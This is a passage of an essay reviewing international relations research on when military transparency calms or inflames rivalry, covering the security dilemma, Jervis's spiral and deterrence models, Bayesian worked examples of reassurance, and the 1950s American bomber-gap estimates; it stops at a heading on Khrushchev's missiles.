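# When military transparency reduces or inflames rivalry: international relations research and its implications for AI

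## What military transparency is and why rivals fear each other

Military transparency means that others can get reliable information about a state's armed forces, its plans or how it makes decisions. A government may hand the information over, inspectors may collect it, or a rival's spies may steal it. Diplomats usually recommend transparency as a way to keep the peace. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether it works, because the same disclosure can reassure one rival and alarm or tempt another.

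How a state reacts to a rival's military transparency depends on what it wants and what it believed beforehand. Suppose a state publishes an accurate count of its tanks, and the number is 800. One neighbour had been planning against 2,000, so it relaxes and perhaps cancels a tank order of its own. Another wants a province across the border and had held back only because it also believed there were 2,000. It now has a reason to attack. A third had assumed 300 and starts building more tanks.

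*Defense Transparency* (Lindsay 2011) contrasts Stephen Van Evera's claim that "Anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war" with Kristin Lord's account of situations in which new information undermined diplomacy, worsened misperceptions or revealed hostile intent, and so made war more likely. Lindsay's definition, which came out of a University of California conference, treats transparency as a process by which a state credibly shares information to reduce miscalculation and build mutual trust. Lindsay admits that without the part about trust, the definition would also fit a state that clarifies the military balance to coerce someone. There is good reason to prefer the broader meaning, which includes stolen war plans and threatening parades as well as friendly briefings, because a definition that includes trust assumes that transparency helps.

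A definition of transparency can also leave out too much. Bernard Finel and Lord built an index from countable things, such as the number of political parties and the frequency of data releases, and deliberately left out how anyone interprets the information. Fluck and McCarthy (2016), in *The Concept of Transparency in International Relations*, object that such an index measures only flows of information, and that information nobody understands is hardly transparent. Findings based on this kind of index therefore describe open societies and leave uncertain what their rivals learned.

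### The security dilemma

John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups living side by side with no authority above them must provide for their own safety, so they gather power to protect themselves from the power of others. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power, even if none of them wants conquest.

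The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same trap in *History and Human Relations* (1951) and called it Hobbesian fear. A government feels its own fear vividly but cannot feel the fear it causes in others. It knows it means no harm and cannot see why anyone would doubt this. Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming this mutual suspicion, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz's thought. If he was right, more facts will do little good, because the problem is how governments interpret them.

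*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) is the standard statement of the idea that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbors, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping lanes could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Before the First World War, British ministers complained that the German fleet could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked that German trade and colonies were at the mercy of the British fleet, whatever Britain intended.

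The usual result is a spiral, a cycle of arming and suspicion between states that did not set out to attack. Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) lists military alerts and new alliances, as well as armaments, as ways a spiral can start. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, classifies spirals by cause and argues that each type needs a different remedy. In the type caused by the security dilemma itself, a state knowingly protects itself in ways that also threaten others. Better information alone will not stop this type of spiral, since nobody is mistaken about the facts.

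Mistakes do fuel other spirals, and Jervis traces these mistakes to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders don't see that their own weapons look threatening, so they take the other side's objections as proof of bad intent. When the US Senate considered the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which felt the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear. The text of the treaty was public, but reading it could not settle Moscow's worry about what the members would do with their combined strength.

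The dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. Jervis notes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong powers on its borders and could not wait, so it interfered in its neighbours' affairs early and often. Even good information about a rival may therefore arrive too late for a state as exposed as Austria.

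### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) set out two accounts of how rivals slide into war. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them. In the spiral model, which is an argument for conciliation, a government punishes or threatens a rival and expects better behaviour. The rival is frightened or angry and behaves worse, the government decides that it was too mild, and two sides with minor differences end up in a serious confrontation. In the deterrence model, which is an argument for refusing to yield, a government makes concessions and expects better behaviour, but the rival sees weakness and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and takes a further step that leads to war.

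The spiral and deterrence models have opposite implications for showing strength. If the spiral model fits, a parade of new missiles confirms the rival's fears, while proof that the arsenal is small and defensive eases them. If the deterrence model fits, the parade deters an attack and proof of a small arsenal encourages one.

Much therefore depends on the rival's motives. According to Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, the deterrence model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, has few interests in common with the defender, knows that the defender wants only the status quo, sees concessions as weakness, and treats backing down on one issue as a sign of how the defender will act on others. General deterrence theory makes few of these assumptions. The spiral model instead starts with security seekers, which are states that want only to keep what they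 have.

History gives reasons not to trust either model too far. British leaders in the 1930s had concluded from the First World War that fear breeds conflict, and according to Jervis, they therefore treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. In 1951, a reviewer in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week* made a similar complaint about Butterfield's essays, finding his Christian charity almost excessive because "the power of bad men" is never negligible. Even the Cold War, which many readers take as the classic example of a security dilemma, may not be one. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being stunned to find Jervis himself arguing that the security dilemma did not cause it.

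Some rivals fit neither model because they want more than they have and are also afraid. Glaser calls them insecure greedy states. The German Empire before 1914 is a plausible example. According to the MIT handout, a state like this may not know it is an aggressor, in which case conciliation may be safer. A single disclosure can both calm and tempt such a state, so its exact contents matter a great deal.

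### Capabilities, intentions and resolve

Teo Chee Hean, then Singapore's defence minister, distinguished in 2009 between true information about military capabilities and reliable information about what a state plans to do with them. Capabilities are easier to show because outsiders can count troops and ships, though Lindsay would also treat doctrine, procurement and civil-military relations as capabilities, and these are harder to see. Intentions are hard to prove and easy to change. Even a sincere government cannot bind its successors, which Jervis sees as a basic limit on trust between states.

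Resolve is a further matter, meaning how much a state is willing to suffer for a particular interest, and even a peaceful state may have plenty of it. Jervis argues in *Deterrence and Perception* that a threat's effect depends on how much harm the target expects and how likely it thinks the other side is to carry out the threat. Deterrence can therefore fail, he argues, when the two sides hold different beliefs about either. A state that relies on deterrence wants its rival to know its resolve, even if it keeps its weapon designs secret.

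The categories affect one another. When Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw missiles from Cuba in 1962, he told President Kennedy that the Russians understood perfectly well that they could not successfully attack the United States. He admitted this weakness to convey that his intentions were peaceful and that Washington had no need to strike first.

### Channels and audiences

Governments praise voluntary reporting more than any other channel. The United Nations created a system for reporting military spending in 1980 and a register of conventional arms in 1991, and nearly all members voted for both. But in 2012 only a third of the 193 members reported any arms imports or exports, and even fewer reported their spending, according to Pieter and Siemon Wezeman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Governments object that publishing this information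 would help hostile planners. The Wezemans think this secrecy is largely an illusion, since their institute maps the world's arms trade from open sources with minimal resources, and a hostile intelligence agency can surely do more. Their argument is convincing for budgets and large weapons but weaker for war plans or for a device whose existence is secret.

Inspections are useful because the inspected state cannot choose everything the visitors see. Jervis argues that they can relieve immediate worries and warn of later dangers, though even a perfect system cannot guarantee that a state will stay peaceful. Spying and satellites need no consent, but analysts have to guess at what they miss. Such guesses contributed to the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" scares of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead. Cooperative overflights, such as those under the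 Open Skies treaty, fall between inspections and spying. A free press and private companies also reveal a great deal without any decision by the government. Le Miere (2011), in *Harnessing the European Experience in Defense Transparency*, partly credits both for Europe's openness and finds that Asia only partly shares the conditions behind it.

A rival government rarely relies on one channel. It checks official statements against its own intelligence, and Lindsay suggests that a message's confidentiality may make it more persuasive than a public statement. Disclosures also reach allies and the public. A low tank count that reassures a rival may worry an ally that depends on those tanks. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how firmly Berlin was backing Austria against Serbia because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor. He feared losing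 the support of the Social Democrats at home and turning British opinion against Germany.

### Private information and the incentive to mislead

The Bethmann example comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which asks why rational leaders ever fight. War is costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to it. One reason they may miss it is private information, meaning what a state knows about its own strength, plans or resolve and its rival does not. Each side could simply tell the other what it knows, but both have reasons to mislead. A state may exaggerate its strength or resolve in order to win concessions or deter a challenge. It may also hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or to avoid showing an enemy where it is vulnerable. Rivals know this, so they discount what they hear from each other. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary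 of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning was true, but Berlin took little notice, since a bluffing Russia would have said the same.

A message is believable when a state with less resolve would not have dared to send it. Mobilising troops meets this test, and so does a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon. Fearon concedes that such costly signals may also raise the risk of the war they were meant to prevent. The strongest theoretical case for inspections and satellites is that they can supply credible facts without anyone having to mobilise. Hidden information is common, though, and usually does not lead to war. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not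 sufficient, so whether a given dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

Secrecy is useful to states, so a state that becomes more transparent gives up an advantage. This helps explain the deadlock Lindsay observed, in which the United States said it could not trust China without more transparency, and China replied that it could not be transparent without more trust.

### What counts as success

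Studies of transparency measure several outcomes, chiefly arms spending, military disputes short of war, crises and war itself, which need not rise and fall together. Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may well drive arms races but denies that it explains war unless something also prevents frightened states from striking a bargain. Accurate news of a rival's strength might push a government to raise its military budget and also persuade it not to start a war that it would have lost, so the same disclosure could count as a failure in a study of budgets and a success in a study of wars. Crises are particularly hard to interpret because states sometimes learn each other's resolve through them, so fewer crises need not mean fewer wars.

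Researchers have connected disclosure to rivalry by these paths:

- Openness calms security seekers when each learns that the other is no threat.
- Better intelligence replaces worst-case estimates, which fill gaps in knowledge with the most dangerous possibility.
- Accurate knowledge of relative strength corrects mutual optimism, the state in which two rivals' hopes of victory are too high for both to be right.
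- Disclosure exposes a weakness, or spoils a weapon that works only while the rival is unaware of it.
- Monitoring makes arms agreements possible by catching cheats, but it can also show an attacker where to strike.
- Evidence that a rival is growing stronger prompts a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop the rival's rise.
- Public debate and a free press make a leader's threats more believable and make it harder for the leader to back down.
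- News of a rival's progress with a dangerous technology changes how fast, and how carelessly, others race to catch up.

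## When openness calms fear between states that want only security

Suppose two neighbouring states each want only to keep what they have, but neither knows this about the other. Jervis models their position on Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag, but anyone who doubts the others' commitment will go after a rabbit. For states, the stag is mutual restraint and the rabbit is a large arsenal.

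Officials can be so unsure of a rival's intentions that they don't consider restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. It compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommended building. It didn't mention the possibility that neither would build.

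Openness can reduce the doubt step by step. A state is at first unsure whether its rival is a security seeker or is greedy, which in this literature means wanting to expand for reasons other than safety. It then sees something a greedy state would be unlikely to do or reveal, such as an army with strong forts and few means of moving abroad. It now thinks the rival is less likely to be greedy, so it cancels or postpones some weapons. The rival, which had the same doubts, sees this and can do the same.

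### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a disclosure should change a government's mind. Suppose the government puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 40%. Inspectors then verify that the rival has a defensive posture, meaning forces suited to holding territory and poorly suited to taking it. Security seekers show such a posture 80% of the time and greedy states 20% of the time. Out of 100 rivals like this one, 60 would be security seekers, and 48 of those would show the posture. Of the 40 greedy states, 8 would show it. The chance that a rival with this posture is greedy is therefore 8 in 56, or about 14%:

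(0.4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14

Now suppose greedy states can imitate the posture 70% of the time. The calculation becomes 28 in 76, and the belief falls only to about 37%. The inspectors report the same true facts, but the government learns very little from them.

Refusing to show anything is also evidence. If only 20% of greedy states can produce the posture, 32 greedy states and 12 security seekers out of the 100 do not show it, so the chance that a secretive rival is greedy rises to about 73%. If imitation is easy, that chance rises only to 50%.

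Whether 14% is low enough for the government to relax depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *G* be what it gains from restraint if the rival is a security seeker that restrains itself in return, and let *L* be what it loses if the rival is greedy and exploits it. Restraint is the better choice when the chance of greed is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). If *L* is five times *G*, the threshold is about 17%, so restraint is justified at 14% but not at 37%. If *L* is ten times *G*, the threshold is about 9%, and even the more convincing disclosure does not justify restraint.

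This fits Jervis's view that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the security dilemma. Some Americans opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb because they thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain." The two camps could have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed about Soviet motives.

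### Jervis's four worlds

In Jervis's account, two variables determine what a security seeker can show that a greedy state would not. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. In an arms race, this affects how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. In a crisis, it affects the decision whether to strike first with the forces already at hand. The second variable is whether observers can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one.

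| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A security dilemma exists, but states may be able to feel safe at the same time |
| **Postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; security seekers can behave differently from aggressors and get warning of attack | Doubly stable |

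Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world. Leaders thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, and they saw little difference between an army for defence and an army for invasion. Disclosure does little good here because security seekers and greedy states own the same weapons. The two percentages in the worked example would be almost equal, so the observer's belief about a state's motives would hardly change. Disclosure may even do harm. Jervis thinks the 1950s, when the superpowers relied on vulnerable bombers and missiles, would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood the risks of their own posture, because they would have felt more pressure to strike first.

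In his view, most periods of history have been closer to the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive postures look alike. In that world, the quantity of a state's arms is a better clue to its intentions than the type. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked what more weapons could be for. His inference was sound in that case, but such inferences are risky because a frightened state may also pile up arms.

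Jervis illustrates the other two worlds with nuclear submarines. Submarine missiles are of little use against the other side's submarines, so if neither side can find the other's, each can ignore how many the other builds. This is the doubly stable world. If anti-submarine weapons work well, attack has the advantage again, but a security seeker can still show restraint by not building them. It may not see the need, because governments poorly understand the fear they cause.

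The balance between offence and defence depends on more than technology. Distance also favours the defender, as George Washington University (2012) notes in a summary of Glaser's later theory. Leaders can also misjudge the balance. Jervis argues that the powers of 1914 could have lived in the doubly stable world if they had understood what trenches and machine guns would do. Exchanging troop numbers would not have corrected that mistake, because it was about how weapons work.

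Telling offence from defence is often difficult. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at." Even forts are ambiguous. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, Central European countries would see that France could not help them and would change their policies. Egypt's air defences looked purely defensive until they covered its attack on Israel in 1973. Yet the conference delegates mostly agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. An inspector who found none of these weapons would have learned something, though less than one who also knew the terrain and the war plans.

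### When a security seeker can prove itself

Jervis does not fully explain why two rational states that want only security would grow more hostile. He notes that states often cannot infer motives from military forces and so assume the worst. Glaser argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this reasoning is flawed. If a rival's build-up gives no information about its motives, a rational state should not change its opinion of the rival. Nor should it assume the worst whenever it is uncertain, because that can lead to needlessly provocative policies.

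Andrew Kydd, a game theorist, offered an explanation the same year in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*. His model of an arms race shows that a build-up can make even rational, unbiased states more fearful because of what each side thinks the other knows. Suppose Country A arms because it fears Country B. B knows that it is harmless and suspects that A may know this too. If A does know, it has no innocent reason to arm, so its build-up looks greedy to B.

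In a hypothetical example, B starts with a 40% belief that A is greedy, greedy states always arm, and security seekers arm only if they are afraid. If B is certain that a security-seeking A would be afraid, B learns nothing from A's build-up and its belief stays at 40%. If B thinks there is an even chance that a security-seeking A would feel safe, the build-up raises its belief to 57%. According to Glaser, Jervis had explored only the extreme case, in which bias convinces B that A feels perfectly safe. Kydd's version requires only that B think A might feel safe. A state that wants to calm its rival may therefore need to reveal its own fears as well as its forces, though governments dislike admitting fear.

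Kydd nevertheless argues in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing: Why Security Seekers Do Not Fight Each Other* (1997) that states that want only security can usually make their motives known. Besides its weapons, a government's ideology and its treatment of minorities and weaker neighbours are evidence of its motives, because a greedy state would have to give up a lot to behave well in all these areas for long. Democracies have an advantage because foreigners can watch them argue about policy.

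His later formal work describes how two states might build trust from a low starting point. They begin by cooperating on something small and move on to larger matters as each sees the other keep its word. The stakes have to be low enough for a nervous security seeker to take the risk, but high enough to tempt a greedy state to cheat, since it would otherwise cooperate on small matters to hide its aims. Jervis had earlier recommended splitting a large transaction into many small ones so that each side would lose little if the other cheated.

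Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is more doubtful. To prove that it is harmless, a security seeker usually has to leave itself more exposed if its rival turns out to be an aggressor. Montgomery argues that this is no easier in Jervis's doubly stable world, where scholars had expected it to be easiest. When defence has the advantage, even greedy states have reason to adopt defensive forces, so a defensive posture reveals very little about a state's motives. In the worked example, this corresponds to imitation rising from 20% to 70%. A state that wants to stand out must then make large concessions. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when observers can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms control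 policies.

Montgomery and Jervis disagree less than they seem to, because Jervis asks when states can be safe, while Montgomery asks when they can learn each other's motives. If defence is strong enough, a state can be safe without knowing much about its neighbour's motives, so it matters less that disclosure reveals so little about them. The problem is harder when offence has a real advantage, because a state then badly needs to know its rival's motives, but the rival would take a serious risk by giving up the weapons that make its motives doubtful.

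Glaser points out that a state seeking only security may still have good reasons to buy offensive weapons, which makes such states harder to recognise. It may have allies to defend, or expect to lose ground at the start of a war and need to win it back. It may also believe that the threat of a counter-attack deters aggression. An accurate inspection that finds these weapons may therefore lead other states to conclude wrongly that it is aggressive.

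### Changing intentions and greedy rivals

A verified posture is evidence only about the present, and since a government cannot bind its successors, the reassurance fades. Suppose the observing government has reached its 14% estimate that the rival is greedy, and assumes a 3% chance each later year that a security-seeking rival will turn greedy. After ten years without fresh evidence, its estimate is back up to about 37%.

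The usual reply is that openness can continue. Jervis points out that an aggressor normally has to build and deploy offensive weapons before it can attack, and can rarely do this quickly or in disguise. If observers can tell offensive postures from defensive ones and keep watching, a security seeker will have time to respond. A single inspection or one-off publication does not provide this continuing warning, and the reply is also weaker for a state as exposed as Jervis's Austria.

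If the rival is already greedy, Glaser writes in *Fear Factor* (2024), the standard prescription is to deter it. In his 1997 article, he notes that a pure security seeker facing a greedy rival may see expansion as a way to become safer. It may then act much like an aggressor, and an outsider could easily mistake its motives.

Some realists doubt that reassurance works between great powers. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) describes the dispute. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that fear of a rival's intentions may keep even two security-seeking states from cooperating, while defensive realists such as Glaser think this is too pessimistic. Rosato (2026) takes the pessimistic side in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right,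 Jervis's two variables matter much less than Jervis thought, and greater openness would rarely lead a great power to arm less. Whether leaders assume the worst about their rivals is partly a historical question, and the archival evidence is mixed.

### How leaders and intelligence agencies read the evidence

Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines how officials judge an adversary's intentions. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Its cases are British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and U.S. assessments of the Soviet Union during the Carter administration and Reagan's second term.

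She compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's aims. The first is that they look at changes in its military strength, and the second is that they look at costly actions, such as joining a binding institution or withdrawing from a foreign war. The third, her own thesis, is that they attend selectively, with political leaders noticing whatever is vivid or fits their existing beliefs and intelligence agencies relying on the subject they know best, usually the rival's weapons. For each case she checked whether opinions changed when each explanation predicted they would, and which evidence officials cited as their reason.

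Carter's advisers watched the same Soviet conduct and drew different conclusions. When Soviet and Cuban forces backed Ethiopia in 1978, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw part of a larger design, and the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw opportunism. That February Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant but did not mention military capabilities. Carter changed his mind only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and believed they had reached an understanding, so he felt personally betrayed. Vance still thought the invasion was mainly defensive.

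Reagan's second term is the most encouraging case for reassurance. Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles in 1987, began withdrawing from Afghanistan in 1988 and proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, came to believe that Soviet aims had changed. The American defence establishment still judged at the time that Soviet military power was growing, which suggests that news about weapons did not persuade them. Reagan had asked Gorbachev for greater transparency in Soviet security policy, but when he explained his change of view he emphasised the reforms, the withdrawal and his impressions from four summit meetings. He was also encouraged when some people whose names he had given Gorbachev were allowed to leave the Soviet Union.

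Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987, wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. Such persistent distrust can be rational. An official who is 99% sure that a rival is greedy, and then sees the more convincing disclosure from the worked example, should still be about 96% sure. But Yarhi-Milo argues that some officials do not revise their beliefs at all, even when the other side has to make real sacrifices to provide the evidence.

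The intelligence agencies reasoned differently from the politicians. Their joint estimates relied mostly on Soviet military strength, which they overestimated in the 1980s, and treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989. Yarhi-Milo also found that the estimates were circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces, then used those projections as evidence of Soviet intentions, which, in the terms of the worked example, counted their starting belief twice.

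The British case shows how badly vivid evidence can mislead. In September 1938 Chamberlain came away from a meeting with Hitler convinced that he was "a man who could be relied upon." Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had reached the opposite view by mid-1934, partly from what the Nazis said openly. Much of the best evidence about Germany's aims was public, but Chamberlain gave more weight to private assurances. Many of his colleagues doubted Hitler earlier than he did. Chamberlain changed his mind only when Germany invaded Czechoslovakia in March 1939, breaking its promises to him.

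These findings count against the idea that governments automatically assume the worst. They also suggest that published force numbers will mainly influence intelligence analysts, while leaders may need to see something more personal or dramatic. However, all three cases involve democracies judging undemocratic adversaries, because the adversaries' archives do not allow the same kind of study. Yarhi-Milo also did not assess who was right about the adversary, so her work shows much more about which signals people notice than about which ones deserve their trust.

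### Experiments on cooperation and empathy

Experiments let researchers change one condition at a time, which archival research does not. Jervis could already cite laboratory games of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. The results supported his claim that cooperation becomes more likely when its rewards rise, when the gains from cheating fall, and when each player expects the other to cooperate. Openness encourages cooperation mainly through that expectation.

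Jervis and Butterfield both blamed the security dilemma partly on governments' failure to see themselves as others see them, so more recent work tests the effects of empathy. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, this idea informed the foreign policy doctrines of two Democratic US administrations, including Barack Obama's.

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments on the publics of China and the United States for *Perspective-Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). They found signs of security dilemma thinking in both countries, but also that scholars had overstated how much it helps to take the other side's perspective. Doing so could backfire when people felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals. Abbe (2026), in a monograph on Chinese and American habits of judgment, also warns that empathy and perspective-taking carry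 risks as remedies for misperception.

Survey respondents are poor stand-ins for Reagan or Chamberlain, who met their adversaries and had advisers. The backfire is still easy to understand, because imagining a rival's point of view gives no new information about the rival, and a person who already believes the rival is greedy will probably imagine a greedy point of view. A verified disclosure at least gives the observer new evidence.

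## The bomber gap and the missile gap

American analysts in the 1950s had far less information about Soviet forces than their successors in the 1980s, who overestimated those forces even with satellites. Foreigners could not travel in most of the Soviet Union, Western agencies had almost no agents there, and outsiders saw the Soviet armed forces mainly at parades that the government controlled. Spying eventually disproved both the bomber gap and the missile gap, so the two scares can be used to test whether better intelligence removes worst-case estimates and whether arms programmes then shrink.

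### The 1955 fly-past

At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet Union showed a single M-4, a new four-engine jet bomber that the Americans named the Bison. A year later, American observers watching rehearsals for the next parade saw ten in the air together. According to the National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper of 27 April for President Eisenhower's National Security Council, the US Air Force reasoned that if ten could fly at once, at least 17 must exist, and that mass production must therefore have begun in August 1954, about a year earlier than analysts had thought. On that basis, it projected that the Soviet Union would build 247 by the end of 1957. The previous estimate had been 50 heavy bombers in service by the middle of that year.

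The more famous display came on 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers in successive formations of ten, nine and nine. Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed.

According to a popular story, the same few aircraft circled out of sight and flew past again, but accounts differ on the details. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that what "appear to have been" the same ten aircraft flew past in different formations, which suggested at least 20 and a total of up to 40. Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) says that ten Bisons and Bears, the Bear being a slower turboprop bomber, passed six times, so observers counted 60. The trick is plausible, since one group of ten could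 have passed three times and lost an aircraft on the way, but Kaplan reports that intelligence analysts thought of the circling explanation only years later and that nobody has confirmed it.

The trick also mattered less than the story implies, because the fly-past added to an alarm that had already begun to change American policy. The Air Force had raised its figures in April. By about June, Time was reporting that Air Force Secretary Harold Talbott had sped up production of the B-52, the main American heavy bomber, by 35%, so that the country would have 500 in 1958 instead of 1959.

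### How ten aircraft became eight hundred

American intelligence agencies record their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates. One of these, the CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (1956), estimated that the Soviet Union had about 40 Bison and 35 Bear bombers in January 1956 and forecast that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The next year, the agencies forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960.

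Kaplan describes how analysts got from a few dozen aircraft to a forecast of several hundred. They worked out the floor space of the Moscow factory from German photographs taken during the Second World War. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that workers would speed up with practice, as they did in American plants, and that the Soviet Union would open a second factory. The forecast also depended on which targets analysts supposed Moscow wanted to destroy. American studies suggested that an attacker would need about 500 bombers to destroy them, so a forecast of about 500 looked right. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) calls this mirror-imaging. Analysts expected the Soviet Union to copy the American bomber fleet even though the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing.

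The 1956 estimate stated that there was too little evidence to forecast the size of the bomber force with confidence, and that the forecast relied partly on how Soviet leaders might judge their own needs. Readers who took away only the number 700 missed these caveats.

Some evidence already suggested that the Soviets were building fewer bombers than predicted. In the 1957 forecast the agencies put the Bison force of October 1956 at 40, the same as in January. Army intelligence objected in a footnote that the factory was building two or three Bisons a month, and that reaching 500 by mid-1960 would take more than ten a month. It proposed a range starting at 180. CIA economists who studied Soviet factory markings saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force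 had assumed, and that output was about half the official figure. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

The economists were right. According to the CIA, the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service. By August 1960, in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the agencies estimated the heavy bomber force, including tankers, at 135, about a sixth of the 800 they had once forecast for that year.

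### A guided tour and a spy plane

In the summer of 1956 the Soviet government invited General Nathan Twining, the US Air Force chief of staff, and officers from other countries to its annual air show. Twining (1956), in *Report From the Chief of Staff of the United States Air Force*, told Eisenhower that his hosts seemed to think they were being generous, but that they allowed close inspection only of equipment that they had reason to suppose the Americans already knew or that hardly mattered in modern air combat. On long-range bomber production he met "a blank wall". The visit strengthened his belief that the Soviet Union was closing the technological gap with the West. A tour that shows a rival's training and research but not the size of its forces can easily leave the visitor more worried.

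By the time Twining arrived, the CIA had begun flying U-2 spy planes over Eastern Europe, taking photographs from above 69,000 feet. The CIA's history of the programme (1992) lists eight flights between 20 June and 10 July 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force claimed that almost 100 Bisons existed, but the photographs covered nine long-range bomber bases and showed none. Because of this evidence, the White House refused Air Force requests for extra B-52s to "catch up".

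Eisenhower could not explain his refusal without revealing the U-2. In November 1956 the CIA began issuing lower Bison figures without saying where they came from. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more funding, while others suspected that the White House had lowered the new ones to save money. The people who knew the truth could not tell them. Even inside the CIA, many analysts who wrote estimates were not cleared to see the U-2 photographs.

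Secrecy partly explains why the forecast of 800 bombers came after the flights that should have discredited it. The forecast also depended on what analysts thought the Soviet Union meant to build by 1960, while the photographs of empty bases showed only what it had in July 1956. The CIA judges that the agencies went on overstating production until the end of 1957.

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president, held three months of hearings in 1956. General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, which operated the American nuclear bombers, testified that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 and might feel that it should attack. The Senate then voted nearly a billion dollars more for the Air Force than the administration had requested, according to a newspaper report in the Papers Past archive. Time's *Airplane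 Slowdown* reports that Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the goal for B-52 production from 17 a month to 20 when Boeing was building about six, then cut it to 15 in 1957. He said that intelligence had overrated Soviet output, and that an improved B-52 was on its way, so a slower schedule would leave the Air Force with fewer old ones. Better information therefore restrained the bomber programme modestly, by lowering a target that Boeing had yet to meet.

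### Khrushchev's missiles

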